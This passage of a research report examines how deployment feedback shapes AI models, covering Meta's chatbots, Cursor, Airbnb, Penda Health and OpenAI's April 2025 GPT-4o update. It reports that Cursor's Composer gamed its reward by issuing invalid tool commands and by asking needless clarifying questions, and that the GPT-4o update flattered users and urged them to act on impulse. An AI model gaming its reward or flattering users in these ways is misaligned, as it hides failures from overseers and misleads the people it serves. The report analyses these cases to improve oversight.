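| Up to 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| Up to 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Within 25 days, the September model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% on its own batch to between 50.0% and 51.3% on later batches, so by that measure it was almost immediately little or no better than guessing on new data.

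Part of the fall may come from an inflated starting point. Pairs in one batch probably share characters, topics and answer styles, so a reward model can do well on its own batch by learning features that don't matter elsewhere. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues found that a reward model predicted 59% of individual annotators' labels before being trained on those annotators' choices. The pairs were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that little of what the September model learned from its own batch carried over to the next.

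This would also explain why the September model's accuracy didn't keep falling. It was 57.2% after 25 days, 55.8% after 56 days and 57.5% after 97 days. If the model had already lost nearly everything specific to its training data by October, its accuracy would not fall much further after that.

Gradual preference drift fits these figures poorly, because it should make old labels less accurate with each month. A single abrupt change in preferences doesn't fit either. If annotators' preferences had changed once, in early October, the October model would have learned the new ones and done well in November, but it scored only 55.7%.

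The bottom row shows that the December model predicted the choices in all four batches about equally well, which is further evidence against a large change in annotators' preferences. If annotators had reversed their preferences between similar answers, a single reward model couldn't have matched both the old and the new choices, unless something in the conversations revealed their date. Standard drift can't explain the fall either, because it doesn't affect which of two answers an annotator chooses.

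Policy shift is a more plausible cause. Meta released one new version of the model between each pair of batches, so every batch could include kinds of answer that earlier reward models had never scored. But Nie and colleagues drew answers from a pool of models and from rewriting instructions, so the timing of releases doesn't establish that policy shift was the cause.

Task shift may have contributed too, since users could create new characters at any time and the addition of images gave them new things to ask for. Population shift could also have contributed, because new users would bring different conversations and new annotators might make different choices. Nie and colleagues kept their annotation guidelines largely the same, so a change in the instructions is an unlikely cause, but they don't say whether the same people labelled every batch. Policy shift and task shift are the most likely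 explanations, but the table doesn't show their separate effects.

Meta could have separated the effects of new prompts and new answers by having annotators compare the December model's answers to September's prompts. If the September reward model also failed on these comparisons, the new answers would be the cause, and if it succeeded, the new prompts would be the more likely cause.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects for policy shift without new labels. As the policy changes, the method retrains the reward model on the original labels, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to write. This improved results in summarisation and chat. The method could also help diagnose why a reward model has become less accurate. Reweighting old labels can't add new opinions, so if it restored the model's accuracy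 on a new batch, the cause would probably be policy shift rather than a change in opinions. The method would not work for answers unlike any in the original data.

Meta restored accuracy just by adding each new batch to the training data, and accuracy on the old batches held steady or improved. These results support collecting new labels every month or so, but give no reason to discount the old ones.

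### Recent prompts against older ones

Fresh labels keep the reward model accurate, but the prompts used in reinforcement learning can also become outdated. To test this, Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the other.

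This is the clearest evidence in either project that repeated collection helps real users' engagement, because the comparison was designed to vary the age of the prompts. However, Nie and colleagues tested this once and give no margin of error for the gain. The gain also required no new human judgements, since the reward model could score answers to either set of prompts.

The reason for the gain is less clear. Prompts here include the earlier conversation, with the model's replies. Recent prompts may have helped because users had begun to ask for different things, or because the replies in them resembled what the current model would have written.

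Another of Meta's experiments shows that those replies can strongly affect training. The researchers removed emojis from the reward model's input so that it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of the conversations it was continuing. Conversations with an older model could pass on its habits in the same way, even if the reward model is up to date.

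### The Hindi repair

Conversations with users also showed that the model often answered Hindi prompts in English or added a translation nobody had asked for. The reward model was biased towards English answers to Hindi prompts, so training with it would have reinforced the fault.

Meta collected examples from live conversations in which the model replied in the wrong language or translated without being asked, and used them for fine-tuning and DPO. It also gathered extra preference pairs to correct the reward model. On a test set of difficult cases, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%.

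Broader measurements were less impressive. Between versions 13 and 15, the share of replies that matched the user's language rose from 62% to 86% for Hindi in its own script and from 58% to 98% for Spanish. For Hindi in the Latin alphabet, which many people use when typing on a phone, it rose from 45% to 90% in version 14, then fell to 87% in version 15. Some of the remaining mismatches may be harmless, such as when a user who mixes languages is content with English, but the problem was further from solved than results on the difficult test set suggest.

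The repair shows what wide deployment can contribute, because users in India constantly met a fault that English-speaking annotators would probably have missed. This case was also unusually easy, since almost everyone who writes in Hindi wants a reply in Hindi. Developers can correct a fault like this without deciding whose preference should prevail, but they can't avoid that decision for humour, politeness or religion.

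Meta has also sought knowledge of local culture by looking for contractors in the United States, at up to $55 an hour, to create chatbot characters for India, Indonesia and Mexico, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Recruiting US Employees To Build AI Chatbots In Hindi* (2025), which relays a Business Insider report. Fluent speakers living abroad can recognise a reply in the wrong language, but they may know less about what teenagers in those countries find funny.

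### Engagement as a target

Both projects measured success largely by how much people reacted to the chatbot or used it. Higher engagement is better evidence that people want more of the product than that the product is good for them. For example, a lonely person who talks to a character for hours adds far more to engagement than someone who gets good advice in one message and goes to see a friend.

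*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes randomised trials in which 3,534 people used models that researchers had adjusted to seek a relationship with the user to varying degrees. Over four weeks, people's desire to continue became less closely tied to how much they enjoyed the conversations, and their psychological and social health showed no discernible improvement. Moderately relationship-seeking models appealed to people most, so a developer who tuned a model for engagement might well end up with one of those.

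Surveys suggest something similar but can't establish cause. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found lower well-being among people who used chatbots for companionship, especially intensive users. Unhappy people may seek out such companionship, or come to rely on it in place of other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and linked sustained chatbot companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Among the 331 participants still using chatbots at follow-up, those who used them more for companionship spent slightly less time with others in person, but the direct association between companionship use and well-being could have been due to chance (p = 0.057).

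None of these studies tested Meta's retrained models, so they don't show that version 14 harmed anyone. Some of Meta's changes were plainly useful. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, according to an AI judge. Other abilities got worse. For example, the score on one programming test fell from 70.0% for version 8 to 55.8% for version 14. This drop matters little for a character meant to entertain, but it would be a problem in a general assistant trained the same way.

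Engagement metrics also don't separate harmless conversations from ones that should never have happened. In 2025, reporters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. Meta has since announced that it is closing its AI characters to teenagers worldwide until a revised version is ready, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. The company applied safety filters throughout the project, but filters only enforce the rules the company has chosen. A better trial would also ask a random sample of users, some weeks later, whether they were glad they had spent time chatting.

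### What the averages leave out

Meta wrote both accounts of its own products, and outsiders can't check the main results. Han and colleagues withheld the numbers behind the 0.95 correlation, and Nie and colleagues define depth so broadly that readers can't tell which behaviour rose. The accounts are more credible because they report unflattering results, including the goodbyes, the loss of helpfulness and the failure of version 12, but a company still chooses which projects to write about.

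Neither account breaks down its A/B results by country, which is the most important omission for regional feedback. Han and colleagues divide them only by use, and Nie and colleagues report language matching for Hindi and Spanish without saying whether engagement rose among speakers of those languages. If a release raised engagement by 5% in regions with 80% of users and lowered it by 5% everywhere else, the overall result would be a 3% gain, and Meta would count the release as a success.

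For character chats, the company could probably calculate these figures from data it already has, because it assigned users at random within every country. Hearts are too rare for this in small markets. If each group in a country received 100,000 answers, the original version would get about 100 hearts, and a 28% increase would add 28. The difference would have to be about 30 to stand out from chance. In such a country, the company could therefore miss a gain as large as the one Han and colleagues found worldwide, or a loss of the same size.

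Disagreement between people is also lost earlier, when developers test the reward model. When three annotators judged the same pairs, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed, but only from 59% to 60% on individual annotators' labels. Nie and colleagues conclude that developers should test reward models on unanimous pairs, because single labels are too noisy. That is sensible if annotators disagree through carelessness, but if they disagree because they come from different cultures, the test discards the cases in which a shared model would have to choose between their preferences.

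## Feedback loops in coding, customer support and medicine

Heart reactions and time spent chatting are weak evidence that an answer was good. In professional settings, later events often provide better evidence, such as whether a programmer keeps or deletes a suggested edit, or whether a patient recovers or comes back. Projects at three companies show how such feedback can shape a product and how much the feedback loop depends on the industry.

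| | Coding (Cursor) | Customer support (Airbnb) | Primary care (Penda Health) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Whether users keep an edit or complain | Staff's choices between draft replies and their verdicts on the sources | Clinicians' comments, ratings and responses to alerts |
| Delay | Usually under an hour | During the case or soon after it | Minutes for clinicians' reactions, 8 to 14 days for patients' recovery |
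| Cost of an error | Broken code, which the user can often undo | Wrong advice to a customer, unless staff catch it | Harm to a patient |
| What the developer updates | The model's weights, up to several times a day | The weights of three models, within weeks | Prompts, alert thresholds and software |

### A new coding model every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with its own model, Composer, which reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request. Developers usually train such models on simulated projects, but simulating the programmer is much harder than simulating the computer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor also trains Composer by reinforcement learning on programmers' live use of it in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026).

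Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs fixed tests on the new version and releases it if it has not become significantly worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

This speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say that the reward is noisy even then, so each update needs a large batch of data. They expect older data to make training harder and increase the risk of over-optimisation. That fits the experiments with simulated judges, but Cursor reports no comparison with a slower cycle, so it is unclear whether a five-hour cycle works better than a five-day one.

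In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. The vendor reported these figures without margins of error or starting rates. If the change is relative and 10% of messages expressed dissatisfaction before, about 9.7% did afterwards. Some of that drop could also come from the faster responses, which would please users even if the code were no better.

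### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Training on live use also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was to deliberately issue invalid commands to tools, such as the one that reads files, on tasks it was likely to fail. This worked because Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid command. Suppose a model succeeds at 60 of 100 tasks and gets 1 point for each success and −1 for each failure, for an average of 0.2. If it issues an invalid command in 20 of the 40 tasks it would have failed, only 80 results count and the average rises to 0.5. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

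The other trick was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged needless ones, and the model made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

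The same trick could inflate one of the A/B results. Suppose users keep 90% of Composer's edits on 80 easy requests and 40% on 20 hard ones, which is 80% overall. If Composer answers the hard requests with questions instead of edits, the share users keep rises to 90%, even though no edit has improved. Cursor doesn't report whether the two groups in its test received equal numbers of edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people trying to finish their work are less forgiving. Their examples only partly support this claim. Live use produced signs of trouble that engineers could detect, but the rewards favoured both tricks until the engineers intervened. Jackson and colleagues say that the editing rate would have dropped sharply if nobody had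 acted. They add that a higher reward must mean a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but in both cases the reward failed to capture this.

Users also can't object to faults they haven't noticed. A security flaw may stay in a company's code for months, and a measure of lasting edits would count the flawed edit as a success. If someone discovers the flaw after 30 days, Cursor could have released 144 newer versions by then. Cursor expects slower but clearer feedback as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

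### Judgements from support staff

Airbnb, the accommodation company, collects feedback from employees who know its policies. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a pilot with 40 support staff who answered customers in the United States by message. One model searched the company's documents, another ranked the results, and a third used them to write replies. Staff saw two draft replies and recorded four judgements:

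1. Which draft was better, and by how much.
2. Whether they would use it, and why.
3. Whether the documents behind it were relevant.
4. What necessary information was missing.

Airbnb turned choices between drafts into preference pairs and used them to train the writing model with a method related to DPO. Judgments about documents and reports of missing information became examples for the search and ranking models. Before training, another language model removed inconsistent or poor examples, including 34.5% of those meant for the writing model. Airbnb then mixed the new data with older data and retrained the models. Each update took weeks, compared with three months under the previous process, in which annotators worked through old cases in spreadsheets and labelling software.

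The pilot covered more than 5,000 cases. The table compares the original models with models trained on each kind of annotation. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Original | Annotation of old cases | Annotation during work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
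| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Match with the sources that staff cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Annotating old cases accounted for between 41% and 70% of each gain, so much of the benefit didn't depend on live feedback. The test cases came from the pilot, which may have favoured the models trained on its data. Staff preferred the retrained model's replies to the original's by 60% to 33%, and the rate at which they used its drafts rose by 4.5%. Zhao and colleagues leave customer satisfaction and case resolution time to future work.

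The reply that staff preferred was not always the one best supported by its sources. When Airbnb trained only on clear preferences, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the match with cited sources fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When it kept only the preferred drafts that staff had also decided to use, helpfulness was 0.718 and the match rose to 0.137. Staff probably checked a reply more carefully when deciding whether to send it to a customer than when choosing the better of two drafts.

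The timing of the question mattered for only one of the four judgements, whether information was missing. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of reports of missing information when staff made them while handling the case, and with 63.9% when they made them afterwards, perhaps because staff forget what they had to look up. Staff could make the other three judgements after replying with no clear loss of quality, which would suit live chat, where customers expect an immediate answer.

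Training on old and new judgements together made the top eight documents more accurate than training on new ones alone, by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones. Keeping old labels also improved Meta's reward models for character chats. But Airbnb's pilot was short and entirely in English, so it provides no evidence about support in other languages or cultures.

### Adapting a medical tool without retraining it

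Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a supervised internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda adapted the tool to clinicians' experience and Kenyan guidelines. Penda changed the prompts and the software around the model but not GPT-4o's weights, so the project does not test retraining.

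In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to ask for advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 uses of this version from mid-2024. Nearly all the advice followed local guidelines, but some mistakes showed a lack of local knowledge. The model read "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are expected in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

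The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 cases, or 7.8%, and judged 37 of these to be major safety concerns. Clinicians adopted the advice fully or partly in 67 of the 115, though follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Penda's earlier audit of 100 cases had found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of cases contained such advice, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 0.03%, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. If Penda's team counted only major concerns, the chance would be about 8%.

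Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 to check notes in the background and show a green, yellow or red signal. Only red interrupts the clinician. In early tests, advice often arrived after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient, so Penda made the checks run when a clinician finishes a section of the notes. It relaxed the threshold for missing details of a patient's history because too many alerts were red. After clinicians complained, it changed the prompts so that the model would not ask for tests the clinics couldn't perform. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds after watching clinicians wait for advice.

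To test the result, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table gives results from March onwards. Its error rates are calculated from the reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error, both reported by Korom and colleagues.

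| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

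The gains also depended on coaching. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then had respected colleagues promote the tool and told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool but stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. The later results therefore measure the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

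Clinicians who know that their managers count red alerts may also learn to write notes that the model rates favorably. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while physicians' ratings showed a 13% reduction. Korom and colleagues suggest that such adaptation may explain the difference. It would be a human form of reward hacking, and a developer who evaluated the tool only with another language model could miss it.

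### What happened to the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that tested whether patients benefited. It followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, this time without extra incentives to use the tool. Expert reviewers again found that diagnoses and treatment plans were better with the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher.

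WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures, but only the adjusted odds were lower. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the tool made patients better or worse off. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so even a trial that included every visit would last about four months. A company that updates its product every week couldn't complete it on a single version.

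Clinicians' reactions arrive much sooner, but they would make poor training labels. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed only 20% of the alerts fully and 57% partly. The experts judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases. These results, and the adoption of harmful advice from the first version, suggest that a model trained to get clinicians to accept its advice could learn to withhold good advice or repeat bad advice.

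Clinicians also gave a thumbs up or down to 12.5% of the second version's responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive. That is far more feedback than most chat products receive, but the ratings don't show which advice was correct. They were more useful for finding faults in the product. About 13% were negative in the first two weeks, while Penda was still revising the prompts, and between 4% and 7% were negative in later weeks.

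Patients' behaviour could be misleading feedback too. In an unplanned analysis, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Some patients may have wanted drugs they didn't need. If Penda had used patient retention as a training reward, the tool could have learned to encourage overprescribing.

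### Rules on updating released systems

In medicine, regulators may also limit how quickly a developer can act on feedback. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including some software, before sale, and certain later changes need another review. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for specified changes in advance. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new marketing application (Ropes & Gray, 2024).

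The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises manufacturers to describe the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Such a plan could suit regular retraining of a model that detects one disease, with fixed tests for each new version. Writing one would be harder for a general model that learns from whatever its users approve of, because the manufacturer wouldn't know in advance what the model would learn.

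The European Union's AI Act deals with continuous learning more directly. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and generally not to coding assistants or customer-support tools. Under Article 15, as adopted in 2024, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A hiring system that learned from its own past rejections would carry this risk.

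*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release. The European Commission's version of the article, as amended to 27 July 2026, keeps this requirement. According to the recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such monitoring helps providers deal promptly with risks from systems that continue to learn. The law firm CMS explains that the original Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These rules don't require anyone to retrain a model on users' feedback.

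The high-risk duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

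### What makes a sector's feedback reliable

Feedback is most reliable when the person giving it can recognise a mistake and has a reason to look for one. Airbnb's staff met both conditions when deciding whether to send a draft to a customer. A programmer meets them when a test fails, but not when an edit has a flaw that no test covers. A patient can tell whether she feels better, but not whether a different drug would have worked faster. Developers in any industry therefore need some checks that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as expert review of a random sample.

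The sample should include tasks that the model avoided. Composer's broken commands and needless questions improved its record by removing difficult cases from it. A support tool could do the same by passing every difficult case to a human, and a medical tool by giving no answer when unsure.

Fast feedback helps correct faults that appear quickly, but it doesn't justify equally fast updates if serious harm takes longer to appear. Cursor could keep releasing versions every few hours while also rechecking a sample of edits a month later and using any faults it found to correct the reward. Penda's follow-up calls serve a similar purpose, though only about 40% of patients responded.

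None of the three projects tested whether a model trained on feedback from one industry improves in another. Zhao and colleagues tested whether their data could help other language models, but all of them were still doing Airbnb's customer support. Helpfulness rose from 0.37 to 0.64 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 0.63 to 0.64 for one with 70 billion.

In Kongsilp's simulated customer service, a model that learned mostly from airline tasks got worse at telecom tasks, which suggests that learning from one industry can even make a model worse in another. Results may not carry over between countries either. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* cautions that the Kenyan findings still need testing in richer countries, where standards of care are already high. A company entering a new industry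 or country should therefore collect feedback there and test the model on local tasks, even if the same method has worked elsewhere.

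## Case reports of updates misled by public feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI released and withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companies seldom explain a failed update in detail, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this one passed the company's tests.

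### How the update reached users

OpenAI trains its updates with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. Its developers test many small changes separately, then combine them into one model. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone. It added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations.

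The combined model did well on fixed tests of mathematics, coding and chat, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who chat with each new OpenAI model said that this one felt slightly off, mostly in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good test results and decided to launch.

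The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI is sure that the model became more sycophantic and that its tests missed this, but it is less sure why. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its "early assessment" in the fuller account is that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably made the problem worse. Memory increased sycophancy in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

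A made-up example shows how changes that each pass when tested alone can fail together. Suppose a frank answer earns 0.6 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes lowers this difference by 0.25. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1, the trained model flatters 3% of the time after one change, 27% after two and 82% after all three.

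To isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would have to train the update with and without the reward and keep everything else the same. It has published no such comparison, and it hasn't disclosed the reward's weight or the A/B results, so the new reward is a plausible but unproven cause. Meta's trial of different weights on heart reactions is better evidence that rewarding approval can make a model less helpful.

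We also can't tell from a single case how often such failures happen. OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If one of the five failed and they were a random sample of all such updates, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. But they aren't a random sample, because a company is more likely to explain a failure that the public has noticed, and an update that made a model slightly more flattering might never attract attention. The case shows that a large company can release a sycophantic model to hundreds of millions of people after favourable tests.

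### Why fresh and accurate ratings did not help

The A/B test gave OpenAI fresh, on-policy feedback, since users were judging the new model's own answers. Users probably did like those answers, and nothing suggests that the company recorded their reactions wrongly. The failure can be explained without any of the five causes of staleness.

A user can like an answer without benefiting from it. Suppose a user tells a model after one bad meeting that she is about to resign, and the model praises her courage. She may give the answer a thumbs-up that evening and regret resigning a month later.

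The A/B test also wasn't independent of the training, because the new reward encouraged thumbs ratings, which are one of the measures OpenAI uses in such tests.

Praise that pleases someone once can become tiresome or harmful when it appears in every conversation. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In simulations, models trained on approval learned to exploit the most vulnerable users, but OpenAI hasn't said whether its update affected some users more than others.

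User feedback also helped OpenAI discover the problem, since it was among the signals the company monitored over the weekend. OpenAI had missed the fault in the small trial and found it within days of the full release, which exposed every user to it.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and there is evidence that it did. The *GPT-5 System Card* claims progress in reducing sycophancy, and *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, quotes the results. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The commentary welcomes the improvement but warns that training against obvious flattery could teach models a subtler kind that users don't notice.

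In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. It reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI designed and ran all these tests itself, and AI models graded the answers in the addendum.

OpenAI had also promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality, and it later added settings for tone and warmth. It consulted a panel of about 1,000 people on the Model Spec, which fits its promise to seek broader public input. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has kept its promises about internal decisions. It said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let testers' doubts block a launch even when the A/B results are good. That last rule might have stopped the April update.

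### Protests over the same model

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. The protesters were not asking for the withdrawn April update, but the model they defended was still known for pleasing people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users valued this tendency as warmth, though others had criticised it as flattery.

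The protesters had practical reasons as well as emotional ones. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 posts in 38 languages, written between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

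These findings complicate the view in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) that the protest can be understood as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about the new model's abilities. A writer who has spent months learning to get good drafts from one model has a practical reason to object when it disappears, even if she is also fond of it.

The protest may also have differed between languages. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, found expressions of attachment in 78% of 74 Japanese posts and 38% of 76 English ones from the first 48 hours. More of the English posts were jokes or otherwise hard to classify, but the figures excluding those posts are still 91% and 56%. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others, but the study didn't test that explanation. Such a small sample of public posts also can't show how Japanese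 users in general felt.

These posts show that users disagreed about bringing GPT-4o back, but not how many were on each side. The posts Lai collected came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag.

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that feedback from people who missed the model had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the demand, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. Wu adds that since September 2025 ChatGPT had sometimes switched emotional conversations to another model, regardless of the user's choice. A count of users, like a majority vote, also does not measure how much each person loses.

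The removal went ahead, and OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Posting under the hashtag peaked around GPT-4o's retirement. Some users tried to build their own substitutes, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026). They could not simply go back to the version they knew. Software developers still had access to older versions, but according to Wu, on 17 February OpenAI withdrew the one that matched later ChatGPT releases. The newest fixed version dates from November 2024.

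OpenAI eventually responded with a form of personalisation, letting users adjust the warmth of one family of models. This suits a disagreement about tone, but it doesn't settle what the model should do when a user who has chosen the warmest setting asks whether to stop taking her medication.

### Tay and hostile users

Unlike the users who approved of GPT-4o's flattery, the group that abused Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 meant harm. Anyone on Twitter could talk to Tay, and the group's coordinated abuse led it to post offensive messages. Microsoft took it offline and apologised for not having foreseen the attack.

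It is uncertain whether the chatbot Tay learned bad behaviour from the public, although many people cite it as an example. According to PCWorld, Microsoft did not explain exactly how the attack worked. Many believed that Tay repeated phrases on request and also added them to its vocabulary. If it only repeated them, the fault was in a product feature, not in learning from feedback.

Meta had Tay in mind when it released BlenderBot 3 on a public website for American adults in August 2022. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that paid workers' conversations may not reflect what real users care about, but that some of those users will be hostile. Meta therefore collected conversations and trained on them later in large batches, so that researchers could filter the data before training and no user could change the model during a chat.

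### How Meta filtered feedback

Ju, Xu and colleagues developed the filters in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. Half of these users were helpful, and half were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

The filter first trains a model on part of the data and has it predict the labels in the rest. If a user's labels disagree with the predictions too often, the filter removes everything from that user. It then removes individual suspicious labels from the remaining users. The table gives the final model's error rate for these trolls and for a better-disguised pattern of hostile labelling. With only helpful users, the error rate was 4%.

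| Labels used in training | Ordinary trolls | Disguised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels removed | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users removed | 23% | 38% |
| Both removed | 12% | 28% |
| All hostile labels removed, with perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

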